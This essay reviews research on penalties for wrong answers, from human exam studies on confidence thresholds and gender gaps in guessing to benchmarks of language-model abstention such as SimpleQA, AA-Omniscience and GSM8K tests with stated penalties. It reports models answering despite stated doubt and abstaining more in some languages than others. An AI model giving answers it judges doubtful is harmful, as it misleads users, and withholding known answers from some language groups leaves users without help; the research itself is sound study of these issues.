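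This argument is strong when the goal is to measure what people know, particularly on long tests. But the main benefit of scoring without penalties is that nobody leaves a question blank, which is what a developer hopes to avoid in a language model. In an exam, a wrong answer does no harm beyond its effect on the score. None of these simulations accounts for the harm of someone believing a wrong answer, so they are poor evidence against penalties in training. They are more relevant to benchmarks, where a penalty could lower the rank of a model that knows a lot but abstains too readily.

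### Knowing the odds and acting on them

Loss aversion changes how people act on their confidence, whereas miscalibration makes the confidence itself wrong, which a well-chosen penalty can't correct. Suppose the penalty is 3, so the threshold is 75%, and a student feels 80% sure of each of ten answers, of which only six are right. The student applies the threshold correctly and answers all ten, expecting to gain two points, but scores 6 − 12 = −6. Leaving them blank would have scored 0.

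In *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, Koriat and Goldsmith (1996) set out to measure monitoring and control separately. Monitoring is judging how likely an answer is to be right. Control is deciding whether to give it, by comparing that judgment with a threshold that depends on the payoffs.

Koriat and Goldsmith gave 71 students at the University of Haifa a general-knowledge test of 60 questions. Some students wrote their own answers and others chose from five options. All of them first had to answer every question and say how likely each answer was to be right. Then they took the same test again, but could leave questions blank. A right answer earned one shekel, and an error cost some students one shekel and others ten. Koriat and Goldsmith then worked out which confidence threshold for answering best matched each student's choices.

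| | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral threshold | 50% | 91% |
| Students' average threshold | 61% | 84% |
| Questions answered, out of 60 | 30.9 | 26.9 |
| Conditional accuracy, adjusted | 81% | 89% |
| Right answers as a share of all questions, adjusted | 45% | 39% |

(The adjusted figures allow for the fact that the students facing the larger penalty happened to know slightly more.)

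A threshold on confidence accounted for 92% of the decisions to answer or skip. The students raised their thresholds when the penalty for errors was larger, but by less than was optimal. Their threshold was 61% under the small penalty, which would be right for a penalty of 1.6, and 84% under the large one, which would be right for a penalty of about 5. They were therefore too cautious under the small penalty and too bold under the large one. No single degree of loss aversion can explain both thresholds. For example, a loss-aversion weight of 2.25 would have given thresholds of 69% and 96%.

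The students were probably bold partly because Koriat and Goldsmith had promised that nobody would have to pay if their losses exceeded their winnings. Once a student's winnings were close to zero, another error cost little or nothing. In one of their earlier experiments, a single wrong answer wiped out all of a student's winnings, and a quarter of the students under that rule made no errors.

The students' confidence was a better predictor of whether they would answer than of whether they were right. Among those who wrote their own answers, confidence had a correlation of 0.97 with answering and 0.87 with being right. Among those who chose from five options, the correlations were 0.93 and 0.68. Koriat and Goldsmith suggest that people rely on their confidence this much because they have no better basis for deciding.

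A further experiment shows how that trust can hurt test-takers. Thirty students took a test that mixed ordinary questions with deceptive ones, such as the capital of Australia, which many people confidently believe is Sydney. Each right answer earned one shekel and each error cost one. When they had to answer every question, the students' confidence on the ordinary questions averaged 31%, and they got 28% right. On the deceptive questions, their confidence averaged 32%, but they got only 12% right.

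When students could leave questions blank, their control was much the same on ordinary and deceptive questions, with thresholds of 68% and 63%. Their monitoring failed on the deceptive questions, where only 21% of the answers they gave were right, compared with 75% on the ordinary ones. They needed 50% to break even. These averages imply that a typical student gained about four or five shekels on the 30 ordinary questions and lost about six on the 30 deceptive ones.

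A larger penalty can make up for some kinds of bad monitoring. If a model or person is always 20 percentage points too confident, a designer who wants a threshold of 75% can set a penalty of 19, which makes answering worthwhile only above 95% felt confidence. This doesn't work when confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Koriat and Goldsmith call this ability "resolution", and in their simulations, raising the threshold without it reduced the number of right answers and left conditional accuracy unchanged. Good resolution doesn't require good calibration. Someone who felt 41% sure of every right answer and 40% sure of every wrong one would be badly calibrated but could still separate them perfectly.

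Even people who monitor their own knowledge well lose some right answers when they withhold the ones they are unsure of. Koriat and Goldsmith simulated a perfectly calibrated person whose confidence takes eleven values, from 0 to 100% in steps of ten, equally often. If this person gives only answers held with at least 50% confidence, accuracy on the answers given rises from 50% to 75%, and the person keeps 82% of the right answers. Raising the threshold to 90% brings accuracy to 95% but keeps only 35% of the right answers. As the threshold rises, each gain in accuracy therefore sacrifices more right answers.

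Higham (2007), in *No Special K!*, tested people on questions from the SAT, the American college admissions test, with penalties of 0.25 and 4. He favoured a statistical model in which people's confidence in their right and wrong answers forms two overlapping bell curves, and a penalty moves the cut-off for answering along them. The pattern of confidence ratings didn't fit the know-or-guess assumption behind formula scoring. Higham presents the model as an alternative to Koriat and Goldsmith's, but both imply that how much a penalty can achieve depends on how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

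### Risk attitudes in language models

The distinction between monitoring and control applies directly to any language model that can abstain. Loss aversion is less certain to carry over. A model may have learned human attitudes to loss from its training text, but later training can change them.

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave risky choices to 20 language models and ran a matching experiment with people. The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, came close to maximizing expected payoff, and their choices changed little between wording about gains and wording about losses. Conversational models were less rational and slightly more like people. Their choices changed with the wording, the order of the options, and whether the researchers stated the odds or showed a history of past outcomes. Comparisons between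 pairs of related open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning is a key reason for the difference.

In *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), prospect theory often predicted the models' choices, even though some of them were reasoning models. Framing effects were much larger in military scenarios than in civilian ones. A model that can compare two plain gambles may be more easily swayed when the same gambles are part of a story. *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* found that models assigned personas made reasonable choices in simple settings but did worse in complex economic ones.

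The same work shows that training can change how models treat losses. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses, made the model's choices more rational on measures related to loss. Reasoning and conversational models also differ in how they treat losses. A designer therefore has no good reason to build the human weight of 2.25 into a model's penalty, and should measure the model's own threshold instead.

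Framing is a more practical worry when a model reads the payoffs in its prompt. "You lose 3 points for an error" and "you get three quarters of a point for abstaining" set the same threshold, but a conversational model may respond to them differently. This is easy to check by running the same questions under both wordings.

Gambles with stated odds test only control, since the model doesn't have to judge how likely it is to be right. A reasoning model could do well on them and still answer badly under a penalty, as the Haifa students did on the deceptive questions. If a model facing a penalty of 3 stops answering once its success rate falls below 90%, it is acting as if the penalty were 9. It may be overcautious or underestimate its accuracy.

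Koriat and Goldsmith's procedure can distinguish errors in a model's confidence from errors in its decisions about when to abstain. The tester first makes the model answer every question and state its confidence, then asks the questions again with abstention allowed. If the payoffs favor answering only above 75% confidence, a model that abstains just below 75% is responding to them correctly, but its confidence is too low if the answers it gives at 75% are right 90% of the time. A model whose stated confidence matches its accuracy but that abstains below 90% is not responding to the payoffs as it should.

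## Who loses marks when guessing is penalised

Under the usual exam formula, candidates give up marks when they skip questions, so a group that skips more loses more marks. Most of the research compares women with men, because studies have repeatedly found that women leave more questions blank. Economists disagree about how many marks women lose as a result.

### Two candidates with the same knowledge

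Kim and Lee take a test of 50 questions with five options each, and lose a quarter of a point for each error. Both know 30 of the answers. On each of the other 20, both have a favourite option with a 40% chance of being right. Kim answers all 20, while Lee answers 12 and skips 8. Each of these uncertain answers earns 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.25 points on average, so Kim averages 35 points and Lee 33. If the examiner dropped the penalty and both answered everything, both would average 38.

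Lee's loss is the number of extra questions Lee leaves blank multiplied by the points each answer would have earned, which vary a lot. The table gives the average number of points Lee loses by skipping eight more questions than Kim.

| Chance that the favourite option is right | Penalty of 1/4 | Penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 26.5% | 0.65 | −3.8 |
| 40% | 2.0 | −1.6 |
| 60% | 4.0 | 1.6 |

A negative number means Lee scores higher. A penalty of 1 sets the confidence threshold for answering at 50%, so at 40% confidence Lee is right to skip and Kim loses points on average by answering. Cautious candidates do badly in exams partly because examiners set the penalty so low that answering nearly always raises their expected score.

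### A laboratory, a maths contest and two admissions exams

Baldiga (2014), in *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, gave practice questions from the SAT's history test to 406 men and women in the Boston area, and varied whether a wrong answer lost points. Without a penalty, everyone answered every question, so willingness to guess could not affect the scores. With a penalty, women answered significantly fewer questions than men. The women and men knew the material equally well and were equally confident, and differences in attitudes to risk explained less than half the gap. Among people with the same knowledge, those who skipped questions scored significantly worse.

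*Brave Boys and Play-It-Safe Girls* (Iriberri and Rey-Biel, 2019) reports a much larger experiment in a real annual maths contest for pupils aged 10 to 17 in the Madrid region. The data cover 9,906 tests from 7,833 pupils over three years. Each test had 25 questions with five options, and a right answer earned 5 points. On the first 13 questions, wrong answers and blanks both earned nothing. On the last 12, a blank earned 1 point, which sets the threshold for answering at 20%, the success rate of a blind guess.

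| | Boys | Girls |
|---|---|---|
| First 13 questions: average left blank | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| First 13 questions: average score out of 65 | 29.5 | 26.5 |
| Last 12 questions: average left blank | 4.51 | 5.40 |
| Last 12 questions: average score out of 60 | 23.3 | 20.7 |

Every pupil faced both rules, so the first part served as a measure of what each one knew. Girls left 0.17 standard deviations more blanks than boys on the first part, and the gap widened by 0.14 on the second. They scored about 0.21 standard deviations lower than boys on the first part, and that gap widened by about 0.05 on the second, or roughly ten more places in a ranking of about a thousand. Tiredness doesn't seem to be the reason, because girls did not fall further behind in the second half of the three previous contests, when one rule covered the whole test.

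In raw points, however, the girls' deficit didn't grow. It was 3.0 points out of 65 on the first part and 2.6 out of 60 on the second. It grew only relative to the spread of scores, which had narrowed, though that still matters in a contest where prizes depend on rank. Scores also fell, from 2.3 points per question to 1.9 for boys and from 2.0 to 1.7 for girls, even though a blank now earned something. If the two parts were equally hard, as Iriberri and Rey-Biel had asked the organisers to ensure, boys and girls alike lost about four points each by skipping questions needlessly.

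The extra skipping by girls was concentrated among the strongest pupils, for whom the gap between girls and boys in questions left blank widened by 0.26 standard deviations. The gap did not change significantly among weaker pupils. It also widened more at ages 16 and 17 than at 10 and 11, though the difference between age groups is only weakly significant.

Far more is at stake in Chile's national college entrance exam. Coffman and Klinowski (2020), in *The impact of penalties for wrong answers on the gender gap*, compared results before and after the exam stopped deducting marks for wrong answers. The change reduced a large gap between women and men in the number of questions skipped. It also narrowed the gap in scores, mainly among high scorers and in maths, social science and chemistry. Unlike the Madrid experiment, the study compared different people under the two rules, so its findings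 depend on the two groups being alike in other respects.

Akyol, Key and Krishna (2022), in *Hit or Miss?*, found that women taking the Turkish university entrance exam were significantly more risk averse than men, but that the difference was tiny. High-ability students were also significantly more risk averse than others. Each question had five options and a wrong answer lost a quarter of a point, so a risk-neutral student would answer when at least 20% confident. They built a statistical model of how students of a given ability decide whether to answer, and used it to estimate how confident each group had to be before answering. In a summary for the economics site VoxEU, they put this threshold at about 26% for high-ability men and 27% for high-ability women.

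A difference of one percentage point matters only when a student's favourite option has a 26% to 27% chance of being correct. Even then, answering would earn 0.08 points on average, as in the top row of the table for Kim and Lee. When Akyol and colleagues simulated the exam with a larger penalty, no penalty or more questions, the proportion of men among the top scorers hardly changed.

### Why the estimates differ

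The findings differ partly because the candidates are taking different subjects. *Gender differences in leaving questions blank on high-stakes standardized tests*, which also uses Turkish admissions data, finds that women skip significantly more questions than men in the quantitative track but not in the others. Within that track, the gap is larger in maths and on harder questions, and it reverses in literature. Akyol and colleagues' simulation of how accurately the exam ranks students covers social science, where these results would predict a small effect.

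In *Assessing engineering students with multiple-choice exams*, De Laet, Vanderoost and colleagues (2016) report a similar reversal among first-year engineering students in Belgium. Their exams let students show partial doubt by crossing out only the options they thought were wrong. In electrical networks, women expressed doubt on 13.4% of questions and men on 10.0%. In philosophy, the figures were 17.6% for women and 22.8% for men. Only about 70 women took each exam, but both differences were statistically significant, and De Laet and colleagues call the reversal strange. It might reflect students' confidence in the particular subject, since a general female aversion to risk can't easily explain it.

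The relative ability of the men and women taking a test also matters. Iriberri and Rey-Biel discuss an experiment in a university microeconomics class in which penalties did not harm women. The women in that class were more able on average than the men, and more able students have fewer doubtful questions to skip. *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess Revisited* (Diez-Rituerto, Gardeazabal and colleagues, 2026) studies a higher-stakes professional exam before and after it reduced the number of options per question and lowered the penalty to the level at which blind guessing earns nothing on average. Women answered fewer questions than men, but the change closed this gap among candidates who answered most of the test.

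Baldiga and the Madrid study also disagree about how much of the skipping is due to risk aversion. In Boston it explained less than half of the gap. Iriberri and Rey-Biel call it the main factor, because the extra gap in blanks was no longer significant once they controlled for it. They measured it with a questionnaire item that asked pupils how sure they had needed to be before answering when a blank earned a point, with options from "absolutely sure" to "always". That is very close to asking pupils how many questions they had skipped, so it's no surprise that the answers account for the skipping. The item also picks up confidence, as Iriberri and Rey-Biel acknowledge. Baldiga's lower estimate is therefore probably the better guide to how much attitudes to risk contribute.

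### Keeping the penalty or dropping it

The case for penalties is that they remove luck from scores. De Laet and colleagues consider students who all know the same number of answers and guess blindly at the rest, because a blank scores no better than a wrong answer. On a test of 30 four-option questions, two students who each know 15 answers and guess the other 15 will differ by about two marks on average, by chance. If a penalty persuades them to leave those 15 blank, they get the same score.

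In the Turkish simulations, raising the penalty from a quarter of a point to a full point improved the exam's precision about as much as lengthening it from 45 questions to 70. The top scorers were more able, on average, under the larger penalty, which is why Akyol and colleagues favour penalties even though they slightly disadvantage risk-averse candidates.

Iriberri and Rey-Biel conclude that a gender-neutral rule must score errors and blanks the same, but doing so did not completely remove the gender gap in their own data. On the first part of the Madrid test, where a blank could never help, 26% of girls and 20% of boys left at least one question unanswered.

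Direr's model of exam scoring implies that a long exam can do without a penalty more easily than a short one. If the exam can't be made longer, whether to use a penalty depends on how much the candidates differ in their willingness to guess, and the studies suggest checking this separately for each subject.

The SAT dropped its quarter-point penalty in 2016. The College Board's *Test Specifications for the Redesigned SAT* (2015) explains that counting only right answers encourages students to give their best answer to every question "without fear of being penalized". It also says the change makes the test more straightforward, removes test-taking strategies irrelevant to what the test measures, and helps students use their time efficiently. It doesn't give differences between women and men as a reason. The College Board also cut the number of options from five to four because the fifth added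 little, which raised the success rate of a blind guess from 20% to 25%. Much of the luck in guessing can even out over the new test's 154 questions.

Another option is to let candidates report how unsure they are instead of making them choose between an answer and a blank. *Gender, Confidence, and the Mismeasure of Intelligence, Competitiveness and Literacy* (2021) describes an experiment with the Raven test, a standard measure of reasoning on which women have tended to score lower than men. When participants could state their confidence in each answer, and were paid in a way that rewarded stating it accurately, women did much better than men.

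### When a model abstains more in one language than another

For a language model, the counterpart of Kim and Lee is a pair of users who ask the same question in different languages. The model may know the answer in both languages but be less confident in one, and the same penalty will then make it abstain more often in that language. When it abstains, the user goes without an answer, whereas a cautious exam candidate who skips a question loses their own marks.

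Yao, Zhou and colleagues measured this for 51 languages in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026). They took 1,000 requests that people might make to a voice assistant, such as asking for the time, and had models from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity identify what the user wanted from 59 options. Each model gave a probability for every option. A program accepted the top option if its probability was at least 90%, and otherwise passed the request to a person. A threshold of 90% corresponds to a penalty of 9.

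Asked for the time in English, OpenAI's model chose the right option with a probability of 98%. It also chose correctly in Swahili and Javanese, but with probabilities of 52% and 30%, so the program would have sent both requests to a person. More generally, among requests that a model got right in both English and another language, the English version passed the threshold more often, by an average of 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points depending on the model.

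OpenAI's model answered 59% of requests in English, 36% in Swahili and 27% in Javanese. This gap was barely visible in its accuracy on the requests it answered, which was 95% in English and 92% in Javanese, the lowest of any language. Nor did any of the other 50 languages differ detectably from English on the usual measure of calibration error. With a penalty of 9 points for each error, the model would earn about 29 points per 100 requests in English and 5 in Javanese.

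Lower confidence is partly justified, because the models are less accurate in most other languages. But when Yao and colleagues adjusted the figures so that every language had the same accuracy, coverage in English was still 6.9 to 9.0 points higher than in the average language. Giving each language its own threshold, chosen to keep errors at 5% of accepted answers, didn't help, and left coverage in English 17 to 19 points above the average of the others. Translating each request into English first cut the gap at the 90% threshold to between 0.8 and 1.4 points.

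The original requests were in English, which might have given English an unfair advantage. Yao and colleagues therefore ran another test with 622 requests written by native speakers of 16 African languages and translated into English by humans. The English translations passed the threshold more often than the African-language versions. The gap was 25 to 33 points among requests the model got right in both versions.

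In some languages, a model's confidence barely separates its right answers from its wrong ones. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) tested seven open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on school and college questions in English and 16 African languages. A randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 82% of the time in English but only 60% of the time in the African languages (chance would give 50%). Even with the best confidence cut-off chosen in hindsight, the models could answer only 7.6% of the African-language questions while keeping their error rate no higher than when they answered every question in English. Recalibrating the confidence made no difference, because it left the order of the answers unchanged.

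It isn't clear how much of this is due to language itself. When Grimbly kept only the hardest English questions, so that the models were no more accurate in English than in the African languages, the gap in how well confidence ranked the answers almost vanished. Confidence was a poor guide on hard questions in English too. When Grimbly instead compared questions that were equally difficult in English, most of the gap remained, but the models were still less accurate in the African languages, so the questions may be harder for them in those languages.

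Yao and colleagues and Grimbly applied external thresholds to the models' probabilities. *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026) examines models that decide for themselves when to abstain, using solvable and unsolvable maths problems in English, French and Greek. When the prompt warned that some problems might be unsolvable, the multilingual models flagged the unsolvable ones about equally often in all three languages, but they rejected more solvable problems in French and Greek than in English. Two models adapted to French or Greek abstained most in the language they were adapted to, on both solvable and unsolvable problems. Adapting a model to a language can therefore make it more cautious in that language without making it better at telling when to abstain.

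The evidence is limited. All three studies compare languages and provide little information about kinds of user, and none trained a model with a penalty for errors. The reversal between maths and literature in the Turkish exam is a reason to suspect that models also differ between subjects, but people's doubts about a subject may have causes that models don't share.

A developer also can't just drop the penalty, as the SAT did, because the model would then give Javanese speakers more answers but get a larger share of them wrong.

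### Coverage and conditional accuracy by group

Yao and colleagues recommend reporting coverage for each language at the threshold actually in use. A developer should report conditional accuracy beside it, and also the model's accuracy when it has to answer everything. Together these three figures give the share of questions on which the model had the right answer but withheld it:

right answers withheld = accuracy when answering everything − coverage × conditional accuracy.

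For OpenAI's model, this was 22% of all requests in English and 32% in Swahili. Each group should get the same questions where possible, and enough of them to measure the gaps reliably. With 100 questions per group, a coverage of 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, which could hide most of the gaps that Yao and colleagues found. With 1,000 questions, the margin is about 3 points.

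If a group has lower coverage but higher conditional accuracy, the model probably abstains too often for that group, and lowering the group's threshold may help. If both are lower, excess caution can't be the whole explanation. On the last 12 questions of the Madrid test, girls answered 55% of the questions and boys 62%, and 46% of the girls' answers were right compared with 50% of the boys'. If the girls had differed only in being more cautious, their conditional accuracy would have been higher than the boys'. When a model shows the same pattern for one language, the developer should first check whether it has less knowledge in that language or is worse at detecting its own errors, because changing the penalty would fix neither problem.

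## Telling a model the penalty and measuring its response

A tester can score a finished set of answers under any penalty, but this doesn't show whether the model could have adjusted to that penalty. To find out, the tester has to state the rewards and penalties in the prompt, ask the same questions under several penalties and compare the responses. These experiments have produced conflicting results. In one, four models nearly always abstained more as the stakes rose. In another, most of the eleven models hardly ever abstained, even when the penalty for a wrong answer was 100 times the reward for a right one.

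### Reading a model's results

Kalai and colleagues put SimpleQA's 4,326 questions to two small OpenAI models under two kinds of prompt. One contained only the question, which they call a closed rubric. The other added that only right answers earn credit, so the model should always make its best guess. The table gives the results per 100 questions. (In OpenAI's earlier run, described at the start, its small GPT-5 model abstained on 52 questions per 100 instead of 63.)

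| | o4-mini, question only | o4-mini, told to guess | GPT-5-mini, question only | GPT-5-mini, told to guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 20.6 | 20.2 | 16.0 | 21.8 |
| Wrong (error rate) | 76.8 | 79.3 | 20.8 | 76.7 |
| Abstained | 2.6 | 0.4 | 63.2 | 1.5 |
| Coverage (share answered) | 97% | 100% | 37% | 98% |
| Conditional accuracy (share of answers right) | 21% | 20% | 43% | 22% |
| Score at λ = 1 | −56 | −59 | −5 | −55 |
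| Score at λ = 3 | −210 | −218 | −46 | −208 |

The error rate here counts wrong answers as a share of all questions, so a model can lower it just by answering less. The score combines everything at a chosen penalty:

score = coverage × (1 + λ) × (conditional accuracy − t).

Here t is the confidence threshold, so a model scores above zero only if its conditional accuracy is above t. Coverage then determines how far its score is from zero. GPT-5-mini's conditional accuracy of 43% was just short of the 50% threshold at λ = 1, and it answered few questions, so it lost only 5 points.

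GPT-5-mini clearly responds to instructions. When told to guess, it answered about 62 more questions per 100 and got about six more right. If its other answers stayed the same, only 9% of the added answers were right, so abstaining on those questions was the better choice under any serious penalty. With the question alone, o4-mini was 4.6 points more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but when both models were told that wrong answers carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini was 1.6 points more accurate.

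A curve of error against coverage shows how a model performs across the whole range of coverage levels, while a single pair of coverage and accuracy figures describes only one. To draw the curve, the tester gets an answer and a confidence for every question, withholds the least confident answers first, and plots the share of the remaining answers that are wrong. The error falls as coverage shrinks if the model's confidence is informative, and stays flat if it isn't. GPT-5-mini's two results give two points on such a curve, with 78% of its answers wrong at 98% coverage and 57% wrong at 37% coverage.

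For a given penalty, the best point on the curve is where the next answers to be withheld would be right with probability t. Withholding more or fewer answers than this would lower the model's score. A curve drawn from confidence figures shows what a model could achieve if someone else chose the cut-off, while stating different penalties in the prompt shows which points the model chooses itself. A model can have a good curve and still choose bad points on it. This is Koriat and Goldsmith's distinction between monitoring and control.

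### A "hallucination rate" that needs accuracy beside it

The best-known public benchmark with a penalty for errors is *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering, which models answer without web access or other tools. The headline score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so each wrong answer carries a penalty of 1. Partly right answers and abstentions score 0.

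The benchmark also has a "hallucination rate", which is wrong answers as a share of all questions the model did not answer correctly:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + abstained).

Artificial Analysis's rate is meant to show what a model does when it doesn't know the answer. The name is confusing because Kalai and colleagues also use it for wrong answers as a share of all questions. In the SimpleQA table, when the prompt contains only the question, GPT-5-mini has an error rate of 21% and a rate of 25% by Artificial Analysis's formula. For o4-mini, the figures are 77% and 97%.

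Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a revised version with the easiest questions removed. At the start of November 2026, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate on it, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, and Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest score, at 54. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) had reported a hallucination rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy.

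The italicized figures below are calculated from the published ones. The 2025 and 2026 rows use different versions of the test, so they aren't strictly comparable.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025) | 16% | 26% | *22%* | *−6* |
| GPT-5, high effort (2025) | 39% | 81% | *49%* | *−10* |
| Claude 4.1 Opus (2025) | 36% | *49%* | *31%* | 4.8 |
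| Gemini 4 Carbon (2026) | *59%* | 11% | *5%* | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) | 68% | *69%* | *22%* | 46 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku and Claude Fable 5.1 gave wrong answers to about the same share of questions, but Haiku's hallucination rate is 26% and Fable's is 69%. The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, and Fable had far fewer of those questions. Excluding partly right answers, about three quarters of Fable's answers were right, compared with about two fifths of Haiku's. Choosing between them by hallucination rate alone would therefore favor Haiku, even though its answers were usually wrong.

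A model that can answer few of the questions can also get a low rate by abstaining on the rest. On an earlier copy of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis gave the lowest rate, 1%, to MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion parameters. Gemini 4 Argon is a much more capable model, but its score wasn't among the top three, which implies that it answered fewer than half the questions correctly. The rate is informative when read alongside accuracy. Gemini 4 Carbon got about 9 percentage points fewer right than Fable and about 17 fewer wrong, so it scores higher whenever the penalty for an error is more than about half a point. At λ = 3, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable about 2.

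Under Jackson and colleagues' score, a model that abstained on every question would get zero, which would have placed it fourth of the 36 models they first tested. They consider this a weakness and suggest that a later version could subtract only half a point per error. That would lower the confidence threshold for answering from 50% to 33%, but the threshold should depend on how bad errors are, not on how the ranking looks. A model that scores below zero, as 33 of the 36 did in 2025, does worse at the chosen penalty than it would by abstaining on every question.

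A bigger problem here is that the prompt doesn't state the penalty. It tells models to be clear if they don't know the answer, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". Like OpenAI's Model Spec, this only ranks abstaining above a wrong answer, so it is compatible with any threshold. AA-Omniscience therefore measures a model's default threshold and whether it suits a penalty of 1. It can't show whether the model would change its threshold if asked.

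The grading can also count hedged guesses as abstentions. In one example given to the grading model, a model answers that it isn't aware who proposed a thought experiment but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. This counts as an abstention, although it gives a user two names, one of them wrong.

### Four models that were told the penalty

For their main experiment, Kalai and colleagues tested four larger reasoning models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) on the same SimpleQA questions. The notes published with the code, *Reproducing the experiments*, list GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5. In the closed-rubric condition, they showed each model only the question, then scored its answers at penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. In the open-rubric condition, the prompt stated a credit for abstaining equivalent to one of those penalties, and the model answered again for each one.

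They wanted to know whether each way of scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a method that reduces hallucinations. Their example was a simple consistency check in which the model answers a question twice, then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. The table shows scores per 100 questions without and with the check.

| Model | λ = 0, not stated | λ = 1, not stated | λ = 0, stated | λ = 1, stated |
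|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 43 → 52 | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 5 → 28 | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 2 → 21 | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 7 → 14 | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 |

The check lowered all four models' scores under ordinary accuracy scoring (the first column of scores). A developer who chose by accuracy would reject it, although it cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from about 28 per 100 to 9. With the rubric stated, the check improved every model's score at all four penalties.

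The improvement at λ = 0 is partly due to the system's design. Abstaining has no benefit there, so Kalai and colleagues replaced the check with a step in which the model picks the better of its two answers. The result shows that a system that reads the rubric can be cautious when errors are penalized without losing accuracy when they aren't, but it doesn't show that the original check is harmless to accuracy.

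The same table shows that stating the penalty, without the consistency check, raised scores at λ = 1 by 3 points for Gemini 3 Pro, 7 for Claude Opus 4.5, 13 for GPT-5 and 20 for Grok 4. For Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, this one added instruction raised the score about as much as the consistency check, which needs two answers and a comparison. Grok 4 still scored only 22 at λ = 1, and would have scored 49 if it had abstained whenever its answer was wrong.

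Claude Opus 4.5 also abstained less when the prompt made clear that wrong answers carried no penalty. Given only the question, it abstained about a third of the time and its accuracy was 37%. With the no-penalty prompt, its accuracy rose to 46%.

In Kalai and colleagues' plots of abstention against the stated threshold, the models abstained more as the threshold rose in all cases but one. They still answered far too often. At λ = 3 and λ = 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by answering nothing. A negative score means that fewer than 75% of a model's answers were right at the 75% threshold (λ = 3), and fewer than 90% at the 90% threshold (λ = 9). A well-calibrated model that followed the threshold would have been above those figures.

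Gemini 3 Pro's failure is the most striking because its answers were already about 72% right with no penalty in the prompt, so it had to be only slightly more selective to break even at λ = 3. The information it needed was available, since the consistency check alone, without a penalty in the prompt, raised its conditional accuracy to about 87%.

Faulty questions don't explain the negative scores. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* estimates that about 3% of the dataset is in error. A model that knew everything but was marked wrong on all of those questions would still score 97 − 27 = 70 at λ = 9.

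Kalai and colleagues interpret the negative scores as a sign of strong overconfidence. That is the most likely explanation, but the experiment can't separate it from poor control over when to answer, because nobody asked the models how confident they were. A model might correctly judge that an answer has a 60% chance of being right and give it even though the penalty made abstaining the better choice. The students in Koriat and Goldsmith's experiment did something similar under their larger penalty.

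### Eleven models that hardly reacted

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found that models responded much less to the stated penalty. They tested eleven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek's V3 and R1, and Kimi K2. The questions were 1,319 school maths problems from GSM8K, 1,273 multiple-choice medical exam questions from MedQA, and 448 graduate-level science questions from GPQA. Every prompt allowed the model to say "I don't know". Four of the five prompt versions also told the model to maximise its expected reward, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining, and −1, −5, −25 or −100 for a wrong answer, depending on the version.

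On GSM8K, the models typically abstained on less than 1% of problems, whatever the penalty. On MedQA, they abstained in none of about 70,000 responses, although their error rates ranged from 6% to 36%.

How bad this is depends on how often the model is wrong. The table gives the average score per question for a model that never abstains. It uses the models' highest and lowest accuracy on GSM8K (96% and 85%) and the highest error rate on MedQA.

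| Penalty λ | Threshold t | 4% wrong | 15% wrong | 36% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | +0.92 | +0.70 | +0.28 |
| 5 | 83% | +0.76 | +0.10 | −1.16 |
| 25 | 96% | −0.04 | −2.90 | −8.36 |
| 100 | 99% | −3.04 | −14.15 | −35.36 |

At the two lower penalties, answering every GSM8K problem was a good policy compared with answering none, and a model that is 96% accurate has few answers worth withholding. The flat results there are therefore weak evidence that models ignore penalties. (Mohamadi and colleagues write that every model's score on MedQA was negative from λ = 5 upwards, but a model that was wrong 6% of the time would average +0.64 at that penalty.) The results at λ = 100 are much stronger evidence. A model that gets a third of its medical answers wrong and never abstains loses about 35 points per question, even though the prompt gives it the option of abstaining and losing none.

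GPQA was an exception. GPT-4o abstained on 22 of the 448 questions when the prompt mentioned no penalty and on 93 at λ = 100. DeepSeek-V3's abstentions rose from 7 to 49. Both models still abstained far too rarely, because at λ = 100 a model should answer only when it is more than 99% sure, and no model got more than about three quarters of these questions right.

The models' written reasoning sometimes took the penalty into account. One GSM8K problem is to find the combined current salary of Adrien and Lylah. Four years ago Adrien earned $40,000, which was 30% more than Lylah, and his salary has since risen by 40%. At λ = 5, DeepSeek-V3 wrote that the problem doesn't give Lylah's raise and that the safest response was "I don't know", but then answered $99,076.92. Mohamadi and colleagues present this as a wrong answer given despite acknowledged doubt. The same pattern appeared in other reasoning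 models tested on AbstentionBench, a benchmark of questions that models should decline.

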